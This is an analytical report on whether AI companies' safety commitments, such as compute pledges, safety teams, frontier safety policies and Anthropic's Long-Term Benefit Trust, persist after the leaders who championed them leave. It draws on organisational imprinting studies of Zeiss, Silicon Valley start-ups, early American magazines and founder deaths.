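# Do AI safety commitments survive the departure of the leaders who made them?

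## What it means for a safety commitment to outlast its author

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public promises about safety. They have pledged computing power to safety research, set up teams to do it, published policies on when a model is too dangerous to release, and written a public purpose into their corporate charters. In this report, a safety commitment is any stated undertaking of this kind. Many began with one or two senior people, often founders, who proposed the commitment and defended it when colleagues wanted the money or chips for something else. These people are the commitment's champions. Several of the best-known champions have since left, and the question is whether what they set up keeps working without them.

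Most of the direct evidence comes from three developers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015. Its founders include Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (president) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist until he left in May 2024). Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its AI labs in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis ran the company until August 2026, when he became chairman and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, began in 2021. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists its seven founders, including Dario Amodei (chief executive) and his sister Daniela Amodei (president). All seven still have a role in its governance.

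"Departure" here also covers a move to a role without authority over a commitment, because a leader can stay at a company and still lose the power to defend the commitment. Hassabis is a borderline case. In a memo quoted in ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, he gave up "day-to-day operational responsibilities", but he stays on as chair and is now also chief scientist of Google's parent company. This probably counts as a departure in a dispute over next quarter's chips, but it may not where the laboratory's long-run aims are concerned. Sutskever's case is clearer. According to sources cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), he had no part in directing his safety team after November 2023, six months before he formally left. The relevant date is when the leader lost authority. Using the resignation date could lead to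 the mistaken conclusion that a commitment failed while its champion was still in charge.

### Four kinds of commitment

A company keeps a resource pledge by delivering the quantity it promised. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. For outsiders to check such a pledge, the company must specify the total from which the share is taken, the date on which that total is counted, and the period the pledge covers. It must also publish how much the researchers received. Without this information, a pledge can go unmet for years before anyone outside the company could show it.

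A commitment to a standing safety team is a promise that particular people will have safety as their job. Whether the team keeps its name matters much less than whether it keeps its remit, has the staff and computing power to carry it out, and can still reach the people who decide on launches. Outsiders can't easily check those conditions. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used thirty yes-or-no indicators to assess eight promises that companies made to the US government from 2023 on. One indicator is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, and they could judge this only from what the company itself had published.

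Written policies are the best-documented kind of safety commitment. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their core as the if-then commitment, under which a company will apply a given safeguard, or stop, if tests show that a model has reached some dangerous capability. To keep such a commitment, the company has to leave it in the policy at its original strength and act on it when the condition is met. Since the condition may not be met for years, the text is often all that anyone can observe.

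Some of these texts promise so little that a company could hardly break them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether they had a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, and none got more than 50%. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may" shut a system down temporarily. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) goes further, arguing that OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks requests safety measures but doesn't require any. That is a fair criticism of the text, but it doesn't establish what the company does. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), OpenAI gave its model Astra the policy's highest rating for cyber capability in September 2026 and said that it had delayed parts of the model's development and launch while it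 strengthened protections. A company can follow a policy that doesn't bind it, but if it later stops, the loose wording leaves no grounds for complaint.

Last, a governance structure is a promise that certain people will hold power over the company for a stated purpose. The main example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect a majority of the board. Keeping the promise requires leaving the legal documents intact and filling the seats with people who care about the purpose. In HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly, and the trustees have to be willing to use their power even then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, worries instead that the Trust looks to him like a body for good governance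 in general and not for AI safety. If he is right, the structure could remain legally intact and still do little for the commitment it was meant to protect.

### Five outcomes and how to tell them apart

After the leader who made it leaves, a safety commitment can be kept, moved elsewhere in the organisation, diluted, kept on paper only, or dissolved. We can tell which has happened by asking three questions in order.

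1. Does anyone in the company still do what the commitment promised? If nobody does, and the text or the team's name is still in place, the commitment is kept on paper only. If those have gone too, it is dissolved.
2. If the work goes on, does it go on at the promised strength? If the amount is smaller, the trigger vaguer or the consequence softer, the commitment is diluted, wherever it now sits.
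3. If the strength is the same, does the same team or document still carry it? If so it is kept, and if not it has moved.

"Kept" and "moved" count as persistence, and the two conditions under the first question count as a lapse. Dilution is harder to classify. The most defensible rule is probably to count a diluted commitment as persisting only while the part that requires the company to give something up is still in force, and to record the dilution either way.

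*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines the second question in detail for written policies. Zhu compared successive versions of developers' safety policies, commitment by commitment, and counted a change as material if it altered the scope, the trigger, the responsible actor, the strength of the obligation, what the company must disclose, or the consequence. One Google DeepMind threshold for AI that speeds up AI research originally gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had sharpened the capability levels. The threshold is still in the policy, but it is now much harder to tell when a model has crossed it.

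To tell whether a commitment was moved or dissolved, one has to look beyond the original document. Zhu collected nine companion documents and found, for example, that Anthropic had moved its security-audit commitments into a separate compliance document without mentioning this in its account of the revision. Someone who read only the main policy would have recorded them as removed. When a team is moved or dissolved, there may be no second document to check. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that when Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July 2026, the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. The announcement of a merger is compatible with at least three of the five outcomes. To choose between them, one would need to know which projects continued, how much computing power they had, and whether anyone could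 still delay a launch.

"Kept on paper only" is the hardest condition to detect, because public documents can't rule it out. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites an argument by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett that pausing development costs so much that companies have a strong incentive to comply superficially. Public documents can also understate compliance, since a company may do the work and publish nothing about it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge of their own scores. Detection therefore depends on people with inside access, such as employees who talk to journalists and, potentially, outside evaluators. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's. OpenAI ran a similar pilot, though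 METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

### Why headcount misleads

Companies that want to show that a safety team is healthy tend to point to its growth, but a team can grow while its share of staff falls. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 staff, 40 of whom work on safety. Some years after the safety team's founder leaves, the team has 55 people, and the company can truthfully say that it has grown by just over 37%. Over the same years, the laboratory has grown to 3,200 staff, so the team's share has fallen from 2.0% to 1.7%. The team would have needed 64 people to keep its original share.

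Whether that is a dilution depends on the promise. If the company promised to keep a team of a certain size, it has more than kept its promise. If it promised to give safety a certain weight among its priorities, the share (the safety allocation) is the better measure, because a larger laboratory tends to produce more work that needs checking. The share is still only a rough guide, since some safety work needs doing once per model, however many engineers built the model, and a team with fewer people and three times the chips may get more done. If a company pledges a percentage of the computing power it has on the day of the announcement and then grows quickly, the pledged amount would be a smaller share of its total every year, even if the company delivered every chip. And when a company folds safety into research, as OpenAI did, the count of safety staff depends on whom it chooses to label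 as safety staff.

### The comparison that the question requires

Even ten cases of a commitment lapsing within a year of its champion's departure can't show that departures matter without knowing how often commitments lapse when the champion stays. Cases fall into four groups, depending on whether the champion left or stayed and whether the commitment lapsed or survived. The AI industry has at least one possible example of each.

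| | Commitment kept | Commitment lapsed or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| **Champion left** | OpenAI's risk policy, still in use after the first head of the team behind it moved on | OpenAI's pledge of computing power |
| **Champion stayed** | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so far | Unilateral commitments in Anthropic's safety policy |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten champions left and six of their commitments lapsed. Counting the four that survived gives a lapse rate of 60%. Suppose also that ten champions stayed. If six of their commitments lapsed too, the departures made no visible difference, but if only one did, the departures look very damaging. Judging the effect of departures therefore requires data on both groups. News coverage is mostly about champions who left and commitments that failed. Almost nobody reports that a founder is still in post and the safety team still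 at work, so researchers have to look for those cases.

Zhu provides some evidence on how common loosening is in general, having traced twelve revisions of safety policies at seven developers. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. By the paper's counts, that is 230 of roughly 536 commitments, or about 43%. This figure is rough because it counts the same commitment again at each revision and leaves out several Anthropic revisions, one of which Zhu checked separately and found had changed very little. Language models helped with the coding, and no second person coded independently. Zhu also did not sort the revisions by who had left, so the figure combines both rows of the table. Still, if something like four commitments in ten loosen at a major revision, then it is fairly ordinary for a policy to loosen after its champion leaves, and the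 departure may have had little to do with it.

### Three rival explanations of a lapse

Even a clear difference between the rows would not show that departures cause lapses, because a lapse that follows a departure has at least three other possible explanations.

A safety commitment may already be failing when its champion leaves, and the failure may be the reason for the departure rather than the result of it. This should be common, because people who care enough to champion a commitment are the most likely to resign when it fails. Evidence for this would be trouble that began before the departure, ideally shown in records from the time, since someone who resigned in protest has a reason to remember the trouble as starting early.

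A third factor, most obviously commercial pressure, may have caused both the leader's departure and the weakening of the commitment. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described that change in the context of delayed models and several senior exits. If Google DeepMind's safety work were to shrink over the following year, the pressure to catch up could explain both the shrinkage and the reshuffle. If this explanation is right, commitments whose champions stayed should weaken at about the same time, in the same company or at its competitors, which the bottom row of the table can also help check.

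The remaining possibility is that the company never carried out the commitment, and the departure only drew attention to that. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their White House promises. The average score was 53%, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting the files that contain a trained model. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which is weaker than proof of neglect. But the scores are reason enough not to assume that a company ever kept its commitment, so the first thing to establish about any lapsed commitment is what the company was doing the month before the champion left.

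The three can also be true together, and Kahn's sources on OpenAI's lapsed pledge offer some support for each. A company under pressure may withhold resources from a team it never fully funded, prompting the team's leader to resign and leaving nobody able to object, so that the departure does further harm. Isolating that harm would require cases where the company was demonstrably delivering on its commitment, the leader who championed it left for reasons unconnected with safety, such as illness or a better job, and the work declined only afterwards.

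## How founders' choices can persist: imprinting theory and historical studies

Organisations often keep features of their early years after the people responsible for them have left. Researchers call this imprinting, and if it applies to safety commitments, some of them should outlast the leaders who championed them. The idea goes back to a 1965 essay by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued that organisations take on features of their surroundings when they are founded and may keep them for decades. He suggested that a feature might last because it still works better than the alternatives, because people have come to depend on it and believe in it, or because competition is too weak to force the organisation to drop it. AI developers can't count on weak competition, so a costly safety commitment would have to last for one of the other two reasons.

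The usual modern definition of imprinting comes from a 2013 review by Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik. During a sensitive period, when an organisation is unusually open to influence, it takes on features that reflect its environment or its founder, and it keeps them even though circumstances later change a great deal. The last condition matters because a feature's persistence is untested until circumstances change. Marquis and Tilcsik also allow for sensitive periods during any major transition after the founding. That makes the theory more useful here, since OpenAI made its computing pledge eight years after it began. It also makes the theory easier to apply too loosely, because in a fast-growing company one can find a transition close to almost any date.

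In *What is organizational imprinting?*, Johnson (2007) studied the founding of the Paris Opera. She found that the founder chose which elements of his time to build into the new organisation, but his dealings with the people whose support he needed did much to shape those choices. If early safety promises came about in a similar way, some of them may owe as much to the recruits and donors whom the founders had to win over as to the founders' convictions. Such a promise could weaken once the company no longer needed those people, even if every founder stayed. Johnson doesn't draw that conclusion, but it seems a fair extension of her case.

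### What carries an imprint to the next generation

For a founder's idea to last, some mechanism must pass it from one set of managers to the next. Markus Becker's *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting* (2024), a study of the German optics firm Zeiss from 1846 to 1990, gives the most detailed account of how this happens. Becker made six trips to company archives and collected or excerpted more than 300 documents. Carl Zeiss founded the firm in Jena, and the physicist Ernst Abbe joined him in 1866 and took over when Zeiss died in 1888. Both men insisted on extreme precision in manufacturing and wanted to design lenses by calculation instead of trial and error.

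Becker calls these two ideas blueprints. Earlier researchers had mostly used the word for a founder's model of how to select, motivate and control people. Zeiss and Abbe had firm views on how to do the work but no such model, and Becker's main theoretical claim is that those views also shaped the firm's structure. He found that they did so through five kinds of early decision, along with teaching, personal example and written rules. All of these can be regrouped into five carriers of the founders' views: people, roles, rules, routines and stories.

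A founder's idea persists most directly through people, because the founder hires those who share it and they go on to hire others. In 1847 Zeiss hired his first recruit, August Löber, who cared about exactness as much as he did and trained the firm's optical workers, directly or through others. Abbe recruited mathematicians and physicists, and by 1903 the firm employed 24 scientists, several of whom were running it. Zeiss also drove people out. In about 1885 he took a hammer to a set of microscope stands that fell short of his standard, and the man who had made them left. This way of passing on an idea fails when the recruits leave together, or when the company grows so fast that newcomers outnumber the people who could have trained them. AI safety teams look exposed to both dangers, and the staff most loyal to a champion's idea are also the most likely to leave with the champion.

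A role works differently, since it can pass to someone who never met the founder. Abbe at first did all the optical calculations himself, then handed them to specialists. Zeiss had two calculation offices by 1899 and five by 1943. After the Second World War the firm split into East and West German companies, and managers at both set up calculation offices again. When a calculation expert retired, his manager presumably looked for another one without reconsidering whether Abbe had been right. But a later leader can leave a post vacant, or fill it and take away its authority. Zeiss's calculation experts were fairly safe from that because the firm needed them to design its products.

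A founder can use formal rules to bind successors who disagree. Abbe transferred ownership of the firm to a foundation in 1891 and wrote 122 paragraphs of statutes for it. They required at least one scientist on the management board and barred the firm from businesses without a close link to science. Abbe added a 58-page commentary to explain his reasons. His successor, Siegfried Czapski, told the workers in 1903 that they had to follow what Abbe had written whether they liked it or not. But someone with enough power can change or suspend a rule. The Nazi administration forced changes to the statutes, which the firm reversed as soon as the regime fell, and the East German state suspended the statutes altogether in 1948. People can also stop following a rule. In its last years, the East German firm had no scientist in its top management.

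The statutes also had the advantage of requiring little change from most of Abbe's managers. He had been designing instruments by calculation for about two decades before he wrote the rules, and he explained that he wanted to specify and make permanent what the firm already did.

Routines pass on through teaching and imitation. Abbe questioned one new manager, Max Fischer, for two hours a day over two years, going through every task and even single letters, and stopped abruptly once he trusted Fischer to act as he would. Bryant (2014) describes something similar in young ventures, where a founding team's shared outlook enters the culture through repeated feedback, and argues that founders can partly plan what they leave behind. Routines don't depend on paperwork. Zeiss lost its patent documents and technical drawings at the end of the war, but the western firm still trained new workers to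 the old standard of precision. People do have to keep practising a routine, because it can disappear during a gap of a year or two. It can also stop fitting when the work changes, which is a real possibility for safety tests designed around one generation of AI models.

Stories about a departed leader preserve that leader's choices less directly, but they can be surprisingly influential. For *Organizational Ghosts* (2023), Bednar and Brown collected qualitative data at two merging organisations where staff still judged things against a former chief executive. Neither man had founded his organisation, but staff spoke of each as its creator. They associated particular practices and objects with these leaders, and remembered or imagined encounters with them when making decisions. Bednar and Brown argue that this protected the old organisation, comforted people, and led them to think less of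 other values. Such memories make it harder for a manager to drop a practice, because colleagues will ask what the former leader would have thought. The finding also matters for safety champions who were not founders, since it shows that later leaders can have a comparable lasting influence.

The same sort of memory can also divide staff. *Of ‘spectres’ and ‘ghosts’* (Galois-Faurie, Barros and Grima, 2022) draws on 38 interviews at a Swiss training company whose founder had sold it and left. For some years, people treated his memory as a flexible point of reference while they moved from his rigid methods to a more caring culture. Then the employees bought the company, and a new strategy returned to the founder's original identity. Staff were now divided between that identity and the one they had since adopted. The company's marketing director organised the interviews, which may have affected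 who took part, but a company would be unlikely to want to publicise such a split. New leaders who invoke a departed champion can't assume that everyone will welcome it.

### When the founders leave early

Abbe had more than thirty years at Zeiss to hire, teach and write rules. Champions of AI safety have usually had a few years at most, so the most relevant study is probably *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase* (De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, 2020), an ethnography of a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. The founders' imprint survived, reinforced by ordinary members, while the new leaders reworked it and connected it to their own aims. De Cuyper and colleagues call the result a sedimented imprint, with later layers on top of the original one. The original layer remained, but its role in the organisation and the way it was expressed had changed.

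This result is mixed for safety commitments. It suggests that a few years or less can be enough to create a lasting influence, and that junior staff can preserve it without help from senior leaders. But the new leaders did much to determine what that influence would mean.

Two older cases also suggest that the successor matters. Bednar and Brown describe how, in 1986, the organisation researchers Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer compared two alcoholism organisations. At Alcoholics Anonymous, the founder's values were so deeply embedded in the structure that his death made little difference to its activities. At the National Council on Alcoholism, the successor diluted and confused the founder's influence, and conflict and fragmentation followed. Two cases can't separate the effect of the structure from that of the successor, but they suggest that a commitment built into the way people work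 can survive an indifferent successor, while one that depends on the leader's personal influence may not.

### What this implies for a team, a pledge and a trust

None of these researchers studied AI developers, so the predictions that follow are inferences from their work.

A safety team can draw on all five carriers, so it should have a reasonable chance of surviving its founder, though some of its work should be more likely to last than the rest. Zeiss's calculation offices lasted at least partly because designing a new lens required them. An AI company likewise needs to test a model before launch if its release process requires a test result, but it can launch its next product without research on controlling AI systems that don't exist yet. So one would expect testing to outlast long-range research after a champion leaves, even when the same person championed both.

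The Zeiss case also suggests that a reorganisation is weak evidence of trouble. The firm's drawing offices later became "development offices" but continued much the same work. A change in whom the team hires after the champion stops approving candidates would be a better sign.

A pledge of computing power should be the most fragile of the three. It is a number in an announcement, which doesn't by itself create a role or a routine. It also comes before the practice it describes, whereas Abbe's statutes benefited from coming after. To last, the pledge would have to become part of how the company allocates its chips, with a standing share in each round, a person whose job includes delivering it, and researchers who plan their experiments around it. After two years of this, cutting the share would mean breaking a habit and disrupting work in progress. If the company falls short from the first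 month, it forms a habit of not delivering, and the champion's departure can do little further damage. The theory therefore suggests that a pledge's survival should depend heavily on how long the company had been delivering before the champion lost authority.

The closest historical parallel to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the Zeiss foundation, whose statutes are still in force in a version updated in 2004. That is encouraging about whether the Trust's legal form can last, but less reassuring about how the Trust will be used. Abbe's statutes gave managers fairly detailed instructions, whereas the Trust's main power is to choose directors, so nearly everything depends on what the trustees and those directors see as their purpose. Abbe could also rely on managers he had trained himself and who felt obliged to him. The first trustees may feel a similar obligation to Anthropic's founders,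 but it is much less clear that the fourth or fifth set will, unless someone selects and teaches them with that in mind.

### How far to trust the theory

The biggest weakness of the evidence is how researchers chose their cases. Becker says he picked Zeiss partly because its persistence was extreme and therefore easy to see. Galois-Faurie and colleagues chose their company after noticing that its absent founder still had a strong presence there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 instrument workshops had founders as strict as Carl Zeiss, and that the strictness lasted a century in five of them. A historian who studied one of the five could describe its carriers perfectly without learning how likely such strictness was to last. The other 195 might also have had loyal recruits, specialist roles and written rules, in which case these carriers wouldn't explain why the strictness survived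 in the five.

Trice and Beyer's comparison partly avoids this problem because it includes a failure. Two statistical studies, one of young Silicon Valley firms and one of firms whose founders died, come closer to solving it.

An imprint is also hard to tell from ordinary inertia. Companies keep many things because nobody has a reason to change them, and a safety team that costs little may last for the same reason. The two explanations predict different outcomes only when keeping a feature becomes expensive or when people have to rebuild it from nothing. The postwar years at Zeiss are therefore the strongest part of Becker's evidence. The western firm started on an empty site, where its managers could have organised research in any way they liked, and they set up the old departments again. They also refused to relax the standard of precision when doing so would clearly have saved money.

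Even this isn't conclusive. The US Army had moved 77 of Zeiss's most important staff to the western zone, and people rebuilding a firm in a hurry will naturally build the kind they know. Precision also sells in optics, so the managers may simply have made a good commercial decision, which is the first of Stinchcombe's reasons for persistence and doesn't depend on loyalty to a founder. The study's most striking finding is that four decades after the split, the eastern and western firms were still patenting in nearly the same technology classes, with a correlation of 0.93. Becker counts this as a lasting effect of Abbe's rule about which businesses the firm could enter, though he accepts that legal force alone can't account for it, because the rule had been suspended in the East. But two optics firms that came from the same company would presumably patent in similar classes even without the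 rule. It would help to know the correlation for two optics firms with unrelated founders.

For AI developers, inertia and imprinting predict much the same thing when safety commitments require little sacrifice, so the survival of such commitments is weak evidence for either explanation. A case that would distinguish the two is a company keeping a commitment after its champion has left, even though this means delaying a launch or giving up a large block of chips.

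In practice, the most important objection is that a value can survive but come to justify different conduct. De Cuyper and colleagues observed the founders' imprint taking on a new function, and Becker cites their study as an example of people getting changes accepted by linking them to the original imprint. A leader who wants to change a practice has good reason to present the change as what the founders really meant. Safety is a broad enough aim to allow this. A company founded to make AI safe can cite that aim to justify holding a model back, or to justify rushing one out on the grounds that the most careful developer should be in the lead. Both arguments may be sincere, and either may persuade staff who joined because of safety.

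So a company's continued use of its founders' language about safety is very weak evidence that a commitment has persisted. Abbe's rule that the board must include a scientist was useful partly because it was so narrow. Anyone could check in a given year whether the board included a scientist, and nobody could satisfy the rule by reinterpreting what Abbe had intended.

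## What statistical studies of young firms found after founders left

Unlike the Zeiss study, the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies covered firms chosen without regard to whether their founders' ideas had lasted. James Baron and Michael Hannan began the project in 1994. They sampled Silicon Valley technology firms that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees, and tracked them until June 2001. Stanford's business school counted about ten papers in major journals that draw on the project (Stanford GSB, 2007).

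### How the Stanford project recorded founders' ideas

The researchers asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had started with an organisational model or blueprint in mind, and asked the current chief executive a parallel question about the present. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) found that answers from the first 100 firms differed in three main ways: what would keep employees attached to the firm, how the firm would choose them, and how it would control their work.

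*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), the project's last major analysis, drew on usable interviews from 156 firms. It distinguished three kinds of attachment, three of selection and four of control. Just over half of the founders fell into five of the 36 possible combinations.

| Model | What keeps employees | Basis for hiring | How the firm controls work | Founders |
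|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task at hand | Peers and culture | 49 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 |
| Commitment | Belonging, or "love" | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the task at hand | Formal procedures | 8 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task at hand | Direct oversight | 5 |
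| No clear type | | | | 70 |

The 1996 papers used an earlier scheme with four models: star, engineering, commitment and "factory". An AI laboratory that recruits people because they share its founders' worries about AI is probably closest to the commitment model, though it also resembles the star model because it competes for exceptional researchers.

These categories describe what founders said they had intended, and founders may have changed their memories to fit how the firm turned out. The researchers had one good reason to think this wasn't a large problem. Founders' recollections predicted how much administration a firm had when it entered the sample, while the current chief executives' answers did not. If people had been fitting their answers to the present, the current chief executives' answers should have predicted it better.

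### Whether a founder's blueprint survived a new chief executive

Hannan and colleagues were mainly interested in which firms failed, but their counts also allow a direct comparison between firms that had hired a chief executive from outside and firms that hadn't.

| | Founder's blueprint kept | Founder's blueprint changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsider appointed** | 18 | 42 |
| **No outsider appointed** | 63 | 33 |

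The blueprint had changed in 70% of the firms with an outside chief executive and in 34% of the others. These figures are probably the closest this literature comes to showing whether a founder's idea outlasts the founder's control. They suggest that change is about twice as common in firms handed to an outsider, but a third of the firms without an outsider also changed their blueprint, and nearly a third of those with one kept theirs.

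Appointing an outsider probably has a smaller effect than the gap between the two rows suggests. Where the founder was still chief executive, the same person may have answered both questions, and people like to sound consistent. Boards that have already decided to change the company also look for outsiders to do it. The second row also includes firms where an insider had replaced the founder, so it isn't limited to firms whose founders stayed in charge.

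In *Inertia and Change in the Early Years*, Hannan, Burton and Baron (1996) found that the star and commitment blueprints were less stable than the engineering and factory blueprints in the first 100 firms. Firms that began with a star or commitment blueprint were also quicker to replace a founder chief executive with a non-founder and to go public. One explanation is that these firms grew fast and attracted investors, who then wanted a professional manager. If so, a founder whose idealism helps a company succeed may lose control sooner because of that success.

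The larger sample doesn't clearly repeat the finding about stability, at least for the commitment model. Seven of the 11 commitment firms still had the founder's model when they entered the sample, compared with 25 of 49 engineering firms and 6 of 13 star firms. The numbers are small, and the researchers had changed their classification in the meantime. No firm moved to the star or commitment model from any of the other four models. Seven firms left the star model, and the only one that joined it had started with no clear type. A founder who wants either model probably has to start with it, and a successor who abandons it may find it hard to restore.

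M. Diane Burton, who helped design the project, and Christine Beckman studied posts below the chief executive in a 2007 paper on what they called position imprints. They argued that the first person to hold a post shapes it around his or her own experience, and that later holders have to work within the role that person created. When the first holder had an unusual background for the job, successors tended to leave it sooner. The head of a safety team is often the first person to hold that post anywhere, and may have combined research, management and internal politics in a way that few other people could. If later heads leave quickly, their departures might therefore reflect how the post was created more than the company's attitude to safety.

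### What it cost to change the blueprint

Hannan and colleagues expected employees to treat the blueprint as part of what the company was, and to react badly when leaders changed it. They tested this by checking which firms later failed. Of the 154 firms they could analyse, 28 failed, meaning they closed, disappeared, or sold themselves in circumstances that commentators described as a failure.

The analysis estimates a hazard, the rate at which firms still operating fail over a short period. It compares each firm with others like it in industry, revenue, venture funding and market conditions. Firms that had changed the blueprint without appointing an outsider had about 3.3 times the hazard of firms that had done neither, and firms that had done both had about 3.1 times the hazard. Firms that had appointed an outsider but kept the blueprint had a hazard about 11% lower than firms that had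 done neither, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

The last result is uncertain because only 18 firms in the sample had an outside chief executive and an unchanged blueprint, and the estimate's margin of error includes a fourfold increase in the hazard. The study gives decent evidence that changing the blueprint was dangerous, but much weaker evidence that changing the leader was safe. Hannan and colleagues also ran a separate analysis, which they don't report in detail, and found no harm from the departure of a founder chief executive after accounting for changes in the blueprint.

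The study also reports that no firm founded on the commitment model failed. This could be due to chance, since 11 firms facing the sample's average risk of failure would all survive about one time in nine.

Share prices followed a similar pattern. Among the 42 firms that went public after entering the sample, those that had changed only their blueprint grew in market value about 5% a month more slowly than those that had changed nothing. At that rate, a firm that kept its blueprint would be worth nearly six times as much after three years as an otherwise identical firm that changed it. The gap was 3% a month for firms where an outsider had also arrived. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the leaders who made the original understanding break it, while they expect a newcomer to change things. Neither kind of change significantly affected a firm's chance of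 going public.

The harm seems to come at least partly from people leaving. *Labor Pains*, an earlier paper from the project, found that changing the blueprint raised staff turnover, which then hurt performance. Departures were concentrated among the most senior employees, who at Zeiss would have trained the next generation.

An alternative explanation is that firms in trouble change how they manage people and then fail because of the trouble. Hannan told Stanford GSB that firms often make such changes to cut costs. The researchers measured blueprints before the failures happened, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, and they found nothing beyond industry, revenue and age that predicted a change. But they could not date the changes, and managers may know a firm is in trouble well before its revenue shows it.

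If the result is right, it gives a new chief executive a selfish reason to keep some safety commitments. Staff who joined because the company promised to put safety first may regard that promise much as these employees regarded the blueprint, so breaking it could drive out the company's most experienced people. A pledge of computing power to one team would be protected this way only if people outside the team had also come to see it as part of the deal they accepted when they joined.

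### Magazines founded for a cause

Most of the Stanford firms existed to make money from technology. *Survival beyond succession* (Haveman and Khaire, 2004) studied American magazines, which often had another purpose. It followed 2,593 magazines founded between 1741 and 1860, of which 2,040 had folded by the end of the period, and tested whether a magazine was more likely to close after its founding editor or founding publisher first left.

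To measure how strongly a magazine promoted a cause, researchers counted words associated with ideology and zeal in 120 magazines' opening statements of purpose. They used the counts to rate religious and social-reform magazines as highly ideological, political, women's and children's magazines as moderately so, and literary, general, agricultural, medical and scientific magazines as the least ideological. Every magazine of a given type received the same rating, so a medical journal that strongly promoted a cause would still have been rated low.

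When a founding editor left, the magazine's failure rate was about 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. The estimate for founding publishers was smaller and could have been due to chance. Haveman and Khaire had predicted this difference, because editors decided the magazine's content while publishers handled printing and money. They also report that losing an editor, or someone who had held both jobs, did more damage to the more ideological magazines. They attribute this to the difficulty of replacing a zealous founder with someone equally zealous.

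An outside backer may soften the loss of a founder. Some magazines had ties to a church, a college or a learned society, which could supply money and help find a like-minded successor. These ties seemed to soften the loss of a founding editor only in strongly ideological magazines, and the evidence fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The idea is still worth taking seriously, since a body of trustees could in principle do the same for an AI laboratory.

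The table's key gives the ideology scale in the opposite direction from the text. Read literally, the key would reverse the main finding, but it is probably a misprint, since the text is consistent throughout. The statistical fit also gets worse in places where the researchers added variables, which shouldn't happen if they analysed the same magazines each time. It seems reasonable to take the direction of the results seriously but put little weight on their exact size. Founders may also have left magazines that were already failing, which would produce the same pattern.

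Closure counts are also a limited guide to whether safety commitments last, because a firm can survive while abandoning its founder's aims. An abolitionist magazine that lost its founder and survived by switching to recipes and serial fiction would count as a success in this study.

### Founder deaths as a natural experiment

All the studies so far have trouble separating the effect of a departure from the reasons for it. Minjae Kim and J. Daniel Kim tried to get around this in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* (2024), using US administrative data on start-ups.

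The study described in Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* began with a simple comparison and found that start-ups generally became less likely to change after a founder left. The researchers then looked only at founders who had died prematurely. Such deaths serve as a natural experiment because they have little to do with the firm's plans. The researchers compared each start-up that lost a founder with nearly identical ones in the same region and industry that didn't, so any later difference between the two groups is more plausibly an effect of the loss.

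Two researchers counted a start-up as having changed if it switched industry or moved location, because government records would capture those changes. According to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, their study covered 33,000 start-ups between 1990 and 2015, and losing a founder reduced the chance of such a change by about 24%. Knowledge at Wharton gives the reduction as about 50%. Each figure comes from the university of one of the researchers. The larger figure may describe recessions, when Rice Business says the effect was up to twice as strong, but neither account explains the difference. If 10% of comparable firms would normally have changed over some period, a 24% reduction would lower that share to 7.6% among firms that lost a founder, and a 50% reduction would lower it to 5%.

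The effect was weaker when the founder had a lot of experience in the firm's industry. Such founders seem more attached to the business they know, so they resist some changes as well as driving others, and the firm loses both influences when they leave. The Kims give the example of Tim Westergren, who kept the music service Pandora to curated radio for years while Spotify let listeners choose any song.

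The overall result runs against the common assumption that a founder's departure frees a company to do something different. Investors often remove founders for that purpose. The Kims' explanation is that change takes authority and the ability to bring resources together, and in a young firm the founder may be the only person with both. The firms that didn't change also don't seem to have been wise to stay as they were. MIT News, relaying a Boston Globe report, says that companies that changed their line of business tended to perform better, especially around recessions.

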